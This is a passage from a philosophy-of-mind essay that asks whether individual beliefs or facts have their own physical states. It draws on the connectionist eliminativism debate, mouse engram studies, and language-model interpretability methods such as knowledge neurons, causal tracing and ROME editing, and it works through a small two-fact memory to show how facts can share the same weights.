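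In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, an overlapping team (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) made the stronger claim that the two kinds of network hardly differ even in the finer description. They downloaded two of the original trained networks and examined groups of neurons in the layer after attention, where Clock and Pizza should differ. In both networks, two dimensions captured more than 99 per cent of the variation within a group, and the points formed the filled disc expected from Pizza. Statistics from hundreds of newly trained networks were consistent with this. The researchers conclude that Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally in practice. One design in their study, which keeps the two inputs separate at first, produced a torus instead. They count this as the same family because the disc is a flattened torus.

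The two papers therefore defend the idea of a common algorithm in different ways, much as Bechtel and Mundale's point about grain differs from Shapiro's point about corkscrews. The evidence for the stronger claim is good, but it concerns one simple task and leaves open how ordinary and fixed attention come to produce the same disc. Later work has not settled the matter. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) cites the 2023 finding as showing that one task can have several algorithmic solutions, and also cites the unified account. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the circular arrangement a robust regularity across studies of modular addition, but Clock and Pizza both start from circles, so finding circles doesn't distinguish between them.

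*Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer case. The researchers trained transformers with two attention layers to sort lists of numbers, typically 16 per list. The training data and its order were the same for every network, and only the starting weights differed. All the networks learned to sort the training lists almost perfectly. When the researchers removed the second attention layer, some networks still sorted perfectly and others got almost every list wrong, with very few in between. Reordering the units could not explain this difference, because removing the layer would affect a reordered network exactly as it affects the original.

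The networks that used both layers could also sort lists much longer than those they had trained on, while the others could not. The networks that relied on one layer failed even on short lists when the numbers were consecutive, which rarely happens in a random sample. So the networks that differed in internal structure also differed in what they could do, as Couch found with eyes.

### When two realisers mean two kinds of state

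Do those networks have the same ability, made in two ways, or two abilities that look alike on most lists? Carl Craver's *Dissociable Realization and Kind Splitting* (2004) discusses a rule, which many cognitive neuroscientists take for granted, that a supposed kind of state should be split into two kinds if it turns out to have two distinct realisers.

Memory is the standard example. After surgeons removed parts of both his temporal lobes, the patient known as H.M. could form almost no new memories of events. Yet over several days he got better at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror, without remembering that he had practised. Researchers now treat memory for facts and events as a different kind of state from memory for skills.

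Craver argues that the rule has limits, and compares the case of memory with an argument by the neurologist V. S. Ramachandran that the self is an illusion. One limit is that a part that can fail separately is not always a second realiser. A car's brakes can fail while its engine runs, but the brakes and the engine are parts of one car, not two ways of making a car. Even where there are two realisers, the reason to split the kind is that each supports predictions that the other doesn't. This is a reason to split the sorting networks, because predicting how one will handle a longer list requires knowing which type it is, but it is not a reason to split the 24 reordered networks.

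If the woman has two groups of connections and either is enough for everything she does with her knowledge of the tower, there is no more reason to split her belief than to split the reordered networks. But suppose one group only lets her say "Paris" and the other only lets her find the right train. After a stroke that destroyed the first, she would still set off for Paris but could no longer tell a tourist where the tower is. We would then do better to describe two states, each of which could have its own place.

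## Does each belief have a physical state of its own?

So far N has been the neural state behind the woman's belief that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. But she has thousands of other beliefs, and the same connections in her brain may contribute to many of them. If no state belongs to the tower belief alone, it is hard to see what an identity theorist could identify that belief with. Some philosophers have gone further and concluded that people would then have no beliefs at all.

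### One belief at a time

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, begin with three things people ordinarily assume about beliefs, which they together call propositional modularity. Each belief has a meaning, since it is the belief that something is so. Beliefs cause actions and further beliefs. They are also functionally discrete, which means that someone can gain or lose one while the rest stay the same.

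Their example of discreteness is Henry, who wakes from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. This is a slight exaggeration because, as Egan (1995) points out in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, anyone who forgets one thing also forgets some of what follows from it. Henry also no longer believes that there is something metal in the refrigerator, but the loss is still very small compared with everything he knows.

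An example about Inspector Clouseau illustrates how beliefs act as separate causes. The butler tells him that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service, and he infers that the butler is lying. He might have reasoned from either belief or from both, and we ordinarily assume that there is a fact about which he did. So one belief can cause the inference while the other, which would also have supported it, plays no part.

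Older psychological models of memory fit these assumptions well. In models like the one Collins and Quillian proposed in 1972, each remembered proposition has its own node, linked to the concepts it involves. A modeller can make the system forget that cats have paws by deleting one node. If the node is left in place, a search of the memory may still finish without reaching it.

### Sixteen propositions in one network

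Ramsey and colleagues contrasted such models with a small neural network, Network A, which they trained on sixteen sentences about dogs, cats and fish. Ten were true, such as "Dogs have fur", and six were false, such as "Cats have gills". They coded each sentence as sixteen ones and zeros, eight for the animal and eight for the feature. "Dogs" was 11000011 and "fur" was 00001111.

The network had sixteen input units for the code, four hidden units, and one output unit. An output near 1 meant "true" and one near 0 meant "false". The researchers trained it with back propagation, a standard method that repeatedly adjusts a network's weights to reduce the error in its output. They stopped when the output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. The trained network also gave the right answers for "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales", neither of which it had been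 trained on.

If every input unit connects to every hidden unit, Network A has 68 weights and five biases (a bias is a fixed number that a unit adds to its total). None of these 73 numbers alone stores "Dogs have fur". The network uses many of them to answer any question, and each one affects the answers to many questions. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether the network's record of one proposition helped produce an answer.

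They then trained Network B in the same way on the sixteen sentences and one more, "Fish have eggs". In the older kind of model, storing the extra sentence would have meant adding a node. But the two networks' weights differed in many places, and no group of differences corresponded to the new sentence. Both networks store the information that dogs have fur, as would countless others trained on slightly different lists. Ramsey and colleagues could see nothing that all these networks had in common when described in terms of weights and units.

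The comparison of A with B may overstate how much one new sentence changes. If A and B started from different random weights, some of the differences between them may only be differences in the order of their hidden units. A fairer test would have been to continue training Network A on all seventeen sentences and see which weights changed. This problem doesn't affect the main observation that each number inside Network A is used for many sentences.

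The argument from these networks to the non-existence of beliefs runs:

1. People ordinarily take beliefs to be discrete, meaningful states that act separately as causes.
2. Networks like A contain no such states.
3. So if human memory works like Network A, people are seriously wrong about what beliefs are.
4. They are so wrong that nothing in the brain deserves the name, so there are no beliefs.

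Ramsey and colleagues argue that if human memory works like this, there are no beliefs, but they don't claim that it does. They restrict the argument to networks that spread information widely, have hidden units that stand for nothing in particular, and are meant to explain thinking itself rather than the hardware underneath it.

A seriously mistaken theory may still be about something real, as Ptolemy's theory of the planets was. In other cases the thing doesn't exist, such as phlogiston, a substance chemists once thought burning things released. Ramsey and colleagues admit that they have no general rule for telling the two kinds of case apart, and say that whether beliefs exist has to be a judgement call.

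### Where critics think the argument fails

Some critics deny that ordinary talk about beliefs assumes anything about how the mind is built. Bogdan (2015) holds that everyday psychology is a practice of gathering and sharing information about one another, not an early scientific theory of the mind. If he is right, no discovery about networks could refute everyday psychology. A dispositionalist can say much the same, since a woman may be disposed to say "Paris" and to book the right train however her memory is built.

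Egan accepts more of the argument, including that beliefs are inner causes and even that they are discrete in something like Henry's way, but she denies that a discrete belief needs a discrete state to realise it. Geneticists treat the gene for sickle-cell anaemia as one thing with one distinctive effect, she says, even if the chemical structure that realises it is not a unit that interests biochemists. Similarly, psychologists could treat a belief as one thing even if it is a scattered arrangement of weights in a theory of networks.

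The gene is a poor example because it has an exact position on a chromosome and differs from the usual version by one letter of DNA. But her general point doesn't depend on that example. It is in effect the realisation view, which allows a belief to be real without having a physical location of its own.

Andy Clark disputes both of the first two steps. According to Stich's *Do True Believers Exist?*, Clark agrees that it must make sense to say which of someone's beliefs caused an action, but he doesn't think this requires discrete states. On his account, a belief caused an action if the person would not have acted without it. Suppose a man sees a car crash and dials 999. He would not have dialled if he had not believed there was a crash, but he would have dialled even if he had not believed that cats have fur. We can know this without finding either belief in his brain. Clark adds that a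 true believer must also grasp the relevant concepts and have a conscious mental life.

Stich replies that Clark's test can give the wrong result. Suppose the belief about the train led Clouseau to his conclusion. Without that belief, he might have thought of the closed hotel instead and reached the same conclusion. By Clark's test, the belief about the train would then have played no part in it, even though it did.

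Stich is right about the test, but the difficulty isn't specific to networks. If two boys throw stones at a window and the first stone breaks it, that stone caused the break, even though the second would have broken the window without it. We can tell by looking at what each stone did on that occasion. The question for a network is whether we can also see what each stored fact did on a given occasion.

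Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, say that we can. They think the argument assumes that when a set of units and connections is active in recalling one item, everything else the set encodes is active too. They deny this and present a network as a counterexample. According to Egan, a single item in their network can be added or deleted even though it is spread over many connections. One might suspect that such a network is not really distributed, and that whatever switches on for one item alone is a local code for it.

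Paul Smolensky had supplied much of the theory behind the argument. In *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988), he treated the numbers in a network as corresponding to features finer than the concepts people consciously use. Stich commented in *From connectionism to eliminativism* that if such models succeeded across a broad range of psychology, very radical conclusions would follow. Smolensky later resisted those conclusions by arguing that networks with the same belief do have something lawlike in common. Stich and Ted Warfield then answered both Smolensky and Clark in a reply that PhilArchive dates to 1991.

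By that time Stich himself had given up the argument's last step. If most of what people say about beliefs is false, whether there are any beliefs depends on how the word "belief" gets its reference. If the word refers only to something that fits nearly everything people say about beliefs, a few mistakes would be enough to show that there are none. If it refers to whatever people have been responding to all along, however poorly they understood it, even large mistakes would hardly ever show that, and we might even have to say that phlogiston exists and is oxygen. Stich came to think that no theory of reference is correct for such cases, and that "there are no beliefs" is probably neither true nor false.

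For anyone trying to locate a belief, the important claim is that a network like A has no separate state for each thing it has learned. That claim matters just as much whether or not such a network can have beliefs, so that question can be left open.

### A memory with two facts

We can work through a very small memory to see how much follows from sharing weights. It must return (1, 1) for the key (1, 0) and (1, −1) for the key (0.6, 0.8). We can think of the first key as what a network computes for a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, with an answer that favours "Paris", and the second as what it computes for the Colosseum, with an answer that favours "Rome". The second table in a transformer's feed-forward block works this way, but its keys have thousands of numbers.

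Four weights are enough, in a table with the rows (1, 0.5) and (1, −2). Each row, multiplied by the key entry by entry and added up, gives one number of the answer:

Tower: 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 1, and 1 × 1 − 2 × 0 = 1

Colosseum: 1 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1, and 1 × 0.6 − 2 × 0.8 = −1

Now we can try to divide the weights between the facts. The tower's share should give the whole answer about the tower and add nothing to the answer about the Colosseum, and the Colosseum's share should do the reverse. Only one division does this:

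| | Tower's share | Colosseum's share | Actual weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| First row | (1, −0.75) | (0, 1.25) | (1, 0.5) |
| Second row | (1, −0.75) | (0, −1.25) | (1, −2) |

The tower's share includes −0.75 because the two keys overlap. Without that correction, the tower's share would add 0.6 to both numbers of the Colosseum's answer. If the memory stored only the fact about the tower, the rows (1, 0) and (1, 0) would be enough. So the numbers needed to store one fact depend on which other facts are stored.

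The second column is used for both facts, because it supplies the Colosseum's answer and also cancels what the tower would otherwise add to it. The weight 0.5 is the sum of −0.75 and 1.25, but the memory has no record of those two parts. This is superposition in weights, which Stich (1994) describes in *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism* as storing the information for one pattern on top of the information for others.

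Even so, the memory can lose one fact at a time. Subtracting the tower's share leaves the rows (0, 1.25) and (0, −1.25). The memory now returns (0, 0) for the tower and still returns (1, −1) for the Colosseum, so it has lost only the fact about the tower, just as Henry forgot only one thing.

We can also tell which fact was active. When the key is the Colosseum's, the tower's share contributes 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 to each number, although all of its weights are used in the calculation. So Forster and Saidel are right that weights can be used to produce an answer without every fact stored in them contributing to it.

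With other keys, the facts are active to some degree. Suppose a differently worded question about the tower produces the key (0.96, 0.28). The tower fact then contributes (0.75, 0.75) and the Colosseum fact contributes (0.35, −0.35), so the answer is (1.10, 0.40). Part of this answer comes from a fact about Rome. We can still say exactly what each fact contributed, but not with the simple yes or no we expect in Clouseau's case.

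Smolensky's claim also holds in this small case. Every memory of this form that returns (1, 1) for the tower has (1, 1) as its first column, whatever else it stores. So the memories that store the fact share a property that we can state in terms of their weights.

But a memory whose keys have two numbers can store only two independent facts. A third key, say (0, 1), already gets the answer (0.5, −2), and that answer can't change unless at least one of the other two does. Network A has a similar limit. The four weights and one bias that lead to its output unit could set the answers to at most five sentences independently, so they can't be divided cleanly into sixteen shares. A large language model can store far more independent facts, but it probably also stores far more facts than any one block has hidden units, so we should expect removing one fact to disturb others at least slightly. Ramsey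 and colleagues may therefore be right about Network A, but its shared weights alone don't show that they are.

### One state, many beliefs

An identity theorist can't say that the stored fact about the tower is the whole table of four weights. She would have equal reason to say that the fact about the Colosseum is that same table, which would make the two facts identical. They are different facts, because the memory can lose one and keep the other.

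The theorist could instead identify the tower fact with its share of the weights. But no part of the machine holds −0.75, and the share would have been different if the Colosseum had never been stored. Likewise, the woman's belief about the tower might become a different neural state when she learned where the Colosseum was. The theorist could also pick out the first column, which determines the tower's answer by itself, but only because the tower's key contains a zero. If the two keys were (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), every weight would help to produce both answers.

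She might also look at the network's activity, since each sentence produces its own pattern across Network A's four hidden units. Ramsey and colleagues answered this proposal by pointing out that most of their readers had believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials but had hardly ever thought about it. The pattern exists only while the network is processing the sentence, so it could at best be an occurrent belief. They also considered identifying the standing belief with the network's disposition to produce the pattern, but objected that the dispositions for different sentences can't be separated. In the two-fact memory, we can remove one disposition and keep the other, but both still depend on the same weights. Anyone who follows Armstrong in identifying a disposition with its underlying physical state therefore faces the problem of two facts and one table again.

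An identity theorist can give up the idea of separate beliefs. Lewis remarked in *Reduction of Mind* that "beliefs" is a misleading plural if the mind represents the world as a map does. A map may show that Lyon is south of Paris and east of Bordeaux, but it has no separate patch of ink for each of these facts, and moving the dot for Lyon changes its direction from every other town. On this view, the woman has one system of belief, which is identical to a state of her brain. The identity theorist can say where that system is but can't locate the belief about the tower any more precisely.

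The facts on a map depend on each other because of what they are about. In the two-fact memory, however, the facts about the tower and the Colosseum share weights only because of how the memory stores them. So beliefs that are independent in content might still have no separate physical states.

Superposition is less of a problem for the realisation view, because one state can realise two things without making them identical. The whole table realises both facts, and their core realisers overlap. To change the Colosseum's answer to (1, 1) without affecting the tower's, an engineer needs to change only the −2, to 0.5. To change the tower's answer to (1, −1) without affecting the Colosseum's, she has to change the second row from (1, −2) to (−1, −0.5). Each fact therefore has a core realiser with a definite location, but both core realisers include the −2.

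People who hold the whole-system view never expected each belief to have its own state, so the example fits their view, but it doesn't show that they are right. The four weights might be a tiny part of a much larger network, and the two facts that share them would still be in one small region of it.

A better reason to favour the whole-system view comes from a case in which one item seems to survive alone. Stich (1983), in *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief*, describes Mrs. T, who gradually lost her memory in old age. In his slightly idealised account, she could still say that President McKinley had been assassinated, but not whether he was dead, or what an assassination or death was. Nearly everyone Stich asked said she no longer believed that McKinley had been assassinated.

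Suppose that a sentence about McKinley was stored in its own place in Mrs. T's brain and that her illness didn't damage it. If she has still lost the belief, then having the sentence stored isn't enough for believing it. So even a memory that stores every item separately might not give each belief a physical state that is sufficient for it.

### Tacit knowledge

Martin Davies (1990) proposed a way for a system to know something without having a separate record of it, which he called tacit knowledge. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) sets out Davies's account and applies it to language models. Tacit knowledge requires less than explicit knowledge, such as a database entry about Paris that a program looks up, but more than giving the right answers. If a network sorts pictures of cats and dogs correctly, its answers might fit a rule about ears and a rule about pupils equally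 well, so the answers alone don't show which rule, if either, guides the network.

On Davies's account, we first group a system's inputs and outputs by meaning. "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "To see the Eiffel Tower, travel to the city of" belong together because the same fact makes "Paris" the right completion for both. We then ask whether a single component is involved every time the system goes from one of these prompts to "Paris". Davies called such a component a causal common factor. A system that had memorised a separate answer to each prompt would have no such factor, even if it gave the same answers. An experimenter could tell the two systems apart by intervening on them, because changing a common factor should change all the answers about the tower's location, while changing one memorised answer should leave the others as they were.

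Davies also required the inputs in a group to share a property that activates the common factor. He called this syntactic structure, although it has nothing to do with grammar, and he thought that distributed networks lacked it. His reason came from Smolensky's discussion of a network that represents coffee in various situations. The pattern for coffee in a cup differs from the patterns for coffee in other situations, and no single pattern for coffee is common to them all. Davies argued that without a shared property, different inputs about coffee may set off different processes, so there may be no common factor.

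Budding replies that this demands too much. She thinks it is enough if the system represents inputs with similar meanings by similar vectors, because similar vectors will tend to go through the same process. The two-fact memory supports this, since the tower's share contributes most of the answer for both (1, 0) and (0.96, 0.28), even though the keys differ. But similarity alone isn't enough, because the Colosseum's key also overlaps with the tower's and must produce a different answer.

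She attributes this grouping to the embedding layer, which supplies the starting vector for each word piece. But that vector is the same in every context, so the embedding layer can't bring "the Eiffel Tower" close to "the iron tower from the 1889 World's Fair". Later attention and feed-forward blocks would have to do that. However, all prompts that use the tower's name start with the same vectors for that name, apart from any position information. For those prompts, a language model comes closer to meeting Davies's original condition than Budding's argument requires.

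Even if a language model has tacit knowledge in this sense, each fact need not have a state of its own. The common factors for the tower and the Colosseum could use most of the same weights, as the two shares do in the small memory. Budding also leaves open whether tacit knowledge should be called knowledge or belief, since a tacit state may be useful for only a narrow range of purposes.

Budding's evidence that language models have common factors comes mainly from one model-editing study, by Kevin Meng and colleagues (2022). After an edit, the model mostly gave the new answer to reworded prompts and its old answers to unrelated ones. Budding takes this to be the pattern Davies's account predicts when someone changes a common factor. She also uses the result to support her claim that similar inputs go through similar processes, so two of the three conditions rest partly on the same experiment.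 She cites other work, including a second editing study and a study of feed-forward blocks that respond to recognisable topics. But a block can respond to a topic without causing the model's answers about it.

Budding is cautious about how much the study shows. The study's scores were high but not perfect, and the model she discusses, GPT-J, was an early one. She notes that a later team could edit facts roughly as well in other parts of a model, and that a common factor might be spread over several layers.

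A further problem is that an edit can carry over to rewordings even if the original fact had no common factor. Suppose the keys (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) come from two wordings of one question, and the memory stores a separate answer for each. An engineer can change the first answer by adding the desired change to the first column. Because the second key begins with 0.6, the second answer then changes by 60 per cent as much. The edit affects both answers because the keys overlap.

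The editing study is good evidence that a model's answers about a new fact can have a common cause across many wordings, but weaker evidence that its answers about the old fact did. To test the old fact, researchers would need to find what produces "Paris" for one wording and disable it without replacing it. If the model then failed to answer "Paris" for other wordings, but still answered that the Colosseum is in Rome, that would be much better evidence that its original answers about the Eiffel Tower had a common cause.

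## Do the parts that control a memory or a fact show where it is?

Biologists look for a memory by interfering with chosen cells in a mouse's brain and seeing whether the memory changes. Engineers look for facts in language models in the same way, by changing chosen numbers. Both can control particular memories or facts quite precisely, but this is weaker evidence about location than it seems, because changing a part that never held a fact can often change what the system does with that fact.

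### Tagged cells in mice

A nerve cell that has just been very active switches on certain genes. Biologists have altered mice so that such cells also make a protein that causes them to fire under blue light. A drug in the mice's food blocks production of the protein, so researchers can withdraw the drug for one training session and tag mainly the cells that are active during it.

Xu Liu and colleagues (2012) gave mice mild shocks in one box while tagging cells in the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus. They then put the mice in a different box, where nothing unpleasant had happened. When they switched the tagged cells on with light, the mice froze, a sign of fear. Mice whose cells they had tagged without shocks did not freeze.

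Steve Ramirez and colleagues (2013) used the method to create a false memory. They tagged the cells that were active while a mouse explored a harmless box, then switched those cells on while shocking the mouse in a second box. The mouse later froze in the harmless box, although it had never had a shock there, and it did not freeze in the same way in a third box. So the tagged cells carried something specific to the harmless box.

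Jin-Hee Han and colleagues (2009) killed a small group of cells in the mouse amygdala that were especially likely to have taken part in a fear memory, and the mice lost their fear. Killing a similar number of other cells there had no such effect.

These results make the tagged cells a good candidate for the core realiser of a memory, but not for the total realiser, since the same cells in a dish would not produce fear. The memory may not even be in these dentate gyrus cells, because they might set off a fear that depends on connections elsewhere.

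Tomás Ryan and colleagues (2015) looked for what lasts in the cells between recalls. After training, they gave mice a drug that stops cells from making new proteins. The next day, the mice showed little fear in the box where they had been shocked, and their tagged cells lacked the strengthened connections that such cells normally have. But shining light on the tagged cells still made the mice freeze. The researchers inferred that the memory had survived in the pattern of which cells connect to which, and that the strengthening only helped ordinary cues trigger it. If they are right, an animal can still have a memory that ordinary tests don't detect.

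### Reading a fact out of a model

Researchers can inspect and change every number in a language model, so they have more ways to look for a fact. Some studies try to read the fact out of a part of the model. Others interfere with a part while the model is running to see whether the answer changes, and others change the weights. People can easily take success at any of these as showing where the fact is. *Knowledge Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, a survey by Wang, Yao and colleagues (2024), states this assumption as a formula, in which components represent the knowledge if an analysis method gets the right answer from them.

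Reading out is the least direct of these methods. A researcher might train a small program, called a probe, to name the city of a monument from the activations at the end of the monument's name. If the probe is usually right, the activations contain information about the city, but the rest of the model may not use it. Sharma and Le (2026) report that information about people's demographic group was strongest in a model's early layers but had most of its measurable influence on the output in later layers. So a successful probe doesn't by itself identify any sort of realiser.

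The idea that facts are in the feed-forward blocks also began with reading. Mor Geva and colleagues (2021) described these blocks as key-value memories. Each row of a block's first table tests for a pattern in the input, and they called this row a key. They called the matching column of the second table its value. Budding gives television series, time ranges and the word "press" as examples of what set off particular keys. A key that responds to television series isn't a fact about any of them, but the finding led researchers to look for facts in these blocks.

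### Knowledge neurons

Damai Dai and colleagues (2022) claimed to have found the neurons behind individual facts. They worked with BERT, an early transformer that fills in missing words, and used "neuron" for one hidden unit of a feed-forward block. Their method gives each neuron a score for its part in producing the right word. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, state the score in this form:

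score = a × ∫₀¹ P′(γa) dγ

Here a is the neuron's normal activation on the prompt, P(x) is the probability of the right word when the neuron has activation x, and P′ is the slope of P. The formula adds up the changes in this probability as the neuron's activation rises gradually from zero to a. If everything else stays as it is, the total is P(a) − P(0), which is how much the word's probability would fall if someone switched the neuron off.

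Dai and colleagues then set the highest-scoring neurons to zero. This made the right answer less probable but left other words largely unaffected. The small effect on other words is more informative than the drop, which is not surprising given what the score measures.

The small number of neurons found is also weak evidence that only a few are responsible. In the procedure that Niu and colleagues followed, a neuron must score at least a fifth of the maximum on a set percentage of the prompts, initially 70 per cent. The researchers then raise or lower that percentage until between two and five neurons remain. This procedure would yield a handful of neurons even if hundreds of others contributed a little.

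Niu and colleagues applied the same method to grammar. They used 1,000 pairs of English sentences that differ only in whether a word such as "this" or "those" agrees with its noun. In BERT, the method picked out one neuron for "this" and "that", and another for "these" and "those". Switching these neurons off changed the probabilities of the words but rarely changed which word was more probable. Niu and colleagues conclude that the feed-forward blocks store patterns of word use rather than knowledge.

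The grammar result alone doesn't establish that. English speakers know that "those" takes a plural, and a model could store grammar and geography in the same kind of place. The weak effect on the model's choices is stronger evidence against the original claim. If two neurons were the whole core realiser of a fact, switching them off should usually change the answer, not just make it a little less likely.

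The method can also pick out different neurons for two wordings of the same fact, as Yuheng Chen and colleagues (2025) found. If one set of neurons goes with "The Eiffel Tower is in" and another with "The city where the Eiffel Tower stands is", the fact can't be identical to both sets. An identity theorist could say that the fact is a larger state that includes both. But some of those neurons may only help the model deal with a particular wording, so the larger state could include parts that have nothing to do with the tower.

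### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced the best-known method for finding where a model recalls a fact. They called it causal tracing, and it uses three runs of the model on one prompt:

1. In the clean run, the model completes the prompt normally, and the researchers record all its activations.
2. In the damaged run, they add random noise to the starting vectors of the subject's name, such as "The Eiffel Tower", so that the model usually loses the right answer.
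3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but put back the clean activation at one position and layer.

The effect of that activation is the probability of the right answer in the restored run minus its probability in the damaged run. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", the probability of "Seattle" was 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the damaged run. If restoring some activation raised it to 0.401, the effect of that activation would be 0.4.

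Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. On average, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation in the last layers, near the end of the prompt, recovered much of this loss, as expected so close to the answer. But restoring one in the middle layers, at the last word piece of the subject's name, also had a large effect, up to 8.7 points. At that position, restoring the output of the feed-forward blocks had an effect of up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

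The noise hides which thing the prompt is about, so a restored activation might help either by supplying something the model knows about the tower or just by restoring the tower's name. Similarly, if rain washes the name off an envelope, a clerk who rewrites it will get the letter delivered, even without knowing where the person lives.

Meng and colleagues helped separate the two with a further experiment, in which they restored an activation but kept the later feed-forward blocks at that position as they had been in the damaged run. Restoring an activation in the lowest layers then had little effect, while restoring one in higher layers worked almost as well as before. This suggests that activations in the low layers carry the name but the feed-forward blocks must still retrieve the fact, and that by the higher layers they have already retrieved it.

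This is good evidence about where the model recalls the fact, at least on average. But tracing restores activations, so if the activation at "Tower" realises anything, it realises the model's use of the fact at that moment. The stored fact is presumably in weights that contributed to the activation, and many weights did.

### Rewriting one table

Meng and colleagues tested whether the weights of a middle layer store facts by trying to rewrite one fact at a time. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats the second weight matrix of one feed-forward block as a memory that returns a value for each key.

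The key is what the block computes at the last word piece of the subject's name, averaged over several short texts that end with the name. The new value takes more work. The method searches for an output that would make the model give the new answer, say "Rome", while changing as little as possible of what it says when asked what kind of thing the tower is. It then changes the table W to

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

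Here k is the key, v is the new value, and Wk is the value the table returned before. C summarises the keys the memory already uses. The superscript T turns a column of numbers into a row. The formula makes the table return exactly v for the key k while disturbing the other stored answers as little as possible.

The small memory with facts about the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, for example, has rows (1, 0.5) and (1, −2). The tower's key (1, 0) gets the answer (1, 1), and the Colosseum's key (0.6, 0.8) gets (1, −1). Suppose an engineer wants to change the tower's answer to (0, 1).

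- For these two keys, C has the rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64), and C⁻¹k works out as (1, −0.75).
- Multiplied with the tower's key, (1, −0.75) gives 1. With the Colosseum's key it gives 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, so a change in this direction affects only the tower.
- The new answer minus the old one is (0, 1) − (1, 1) = (−1, 0), which is Λ.
- The change therefore has the rows (−1, 0.75) and (0, 0).

The edited rows are (0, 1.25) and (1, −2). The memory now returns (0, 1) for the tower and still returns (1, −1) for the Colosseum.

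The edit works this cleanly because the memory has room for two facts and holds only two. Suppose the memory also had to keep its answer of (0.5, −2) for a third key, (0, 1), and C included that key. The tower's answer would still change as the engineer wanted, but the first number of the Colosseum's answer would fall from 1 to about 0.63, and the first number of the third answer would rise from 0.5 to about 0.79. Edits to a real table, which serves far more keys, should also cause some unwanted changes like these.

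Meng and colleagues tested ROME by using it to teach GPT-2 XL 7,500 false statements, each separately. The first two columns below give the percentage of cases in which the model assigned a higher probability to the new answer than to the true one. The last column gives the percentage in which it still assigned a higher probability to the true answer for similar subjects, such as other landmarks in the same city.

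| Method | New answer | New answer, reworded prompt | True answer, similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |
| Further training of one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

ROME scored 99.9, 99.1 and 78.9 on GPT-J, which has about six billion weights. These are impressive results for a change to one table, and they suggest that the tower's key stays much the same across prompts and differs from the keys of other landmarks.

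But successful edits don't show that the old fact was in the table, because the formula makes the table return v for k whatever it held before. If the small memory had contained only zeros, the same steps would have produced the rows (0, 0) and (1, −0.75), and it would still have returned (0, 1) for the tower. A successful edit shows that the layer can supply an answer about the tower and that the rest of the model will pass it on.

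An edited fact may be easier to find than an ordinary one. The rows that ROME adds are all multiples of a single row, as (−1, 0.75) and (0, 0) are both multiples of (1, −0.75). *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) describes how one may use this pattern to identify the edited layer. Ordinary training makes many overlapping changes, which don't have this pattern. The change to this table is the only difference between the edited model and the original, so the edited model has a clear core realiser for "Rome". The original model need not have had a core realiser for "Paris" in the same place.

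### Edits in the wrong layer

Meng and colleagues compared layers and found that edits worked best, on average, in roughly the same middle layers that they had identified by tracing. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether the match also holds for individual facts. If it does, and tracing locates one fact in layer 5 and another in layer 17, the first should be easier to edit in layer 5 and the second in layer 17.

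"Does Localization Inform Editing?" used 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. For each fact and layer, it measured the tracing effect and the success of a ROME edit, defined as the rise in the new answer's probability divided by the largest rise possible. At layer 6, where engineers normally apply ROME to this model, facts with a larger tracing effect were slightly harder to edit, with a correlation of −0.13. At most other layers there was almost no relation. The layer edited accounted for 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8 per cent.

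ROME's average success was 99 per cent at layer 6 and above 96 per cent at every other layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, so one might object that there was hardly any variation for tracing to explain. But they also tried other measures of success and three other ways of changing the weights. Some of these combinations left much more variation, and tracing still never accounted for more than an extra 3.2 per cent of it.

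They also tried tasks other than inserting a false answer. Tracing was no more help in making the true answer less probable, even though knowing the location of the old fact should be especially useful for that. It helped most, though still very little, when the task was to produce the true answer from a prompt with noise added to the subject's name. Tracing measurements are made under nearly the same conditions.

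Edits succeed in almost every layer, which is a problem for the identity view. If a successful edit showed that the fact was identical to weights in the edited layer, the fact would be identical to weights in layer 5 and also to different weights in layer 17. Each edit does produce a core realiser, because the edited model differs from the original only in that layer, but an engineer could have produced that difference in almost any layer.

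Hase and colleagues suggest that a model builds up information about the subject over many layers, so a strong enough change in one layer can override what the others contribute. They summarise the idea as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." If so, editing one layer can change the model's answer even when the fact is stored in another. Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any middle layer could store any fact equally well. That conjecture fits the later result better than it fits the claim that tracing finds a special place.

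Meng and colleagues cite a finding that changing the order of a transformer's layers makes little difference, but Hase and colleagues cite one that swapping layers does great damage. If the second finding is right, it is puzzling that an edit can work in so many layers. Hase and colleagues leave that question open.

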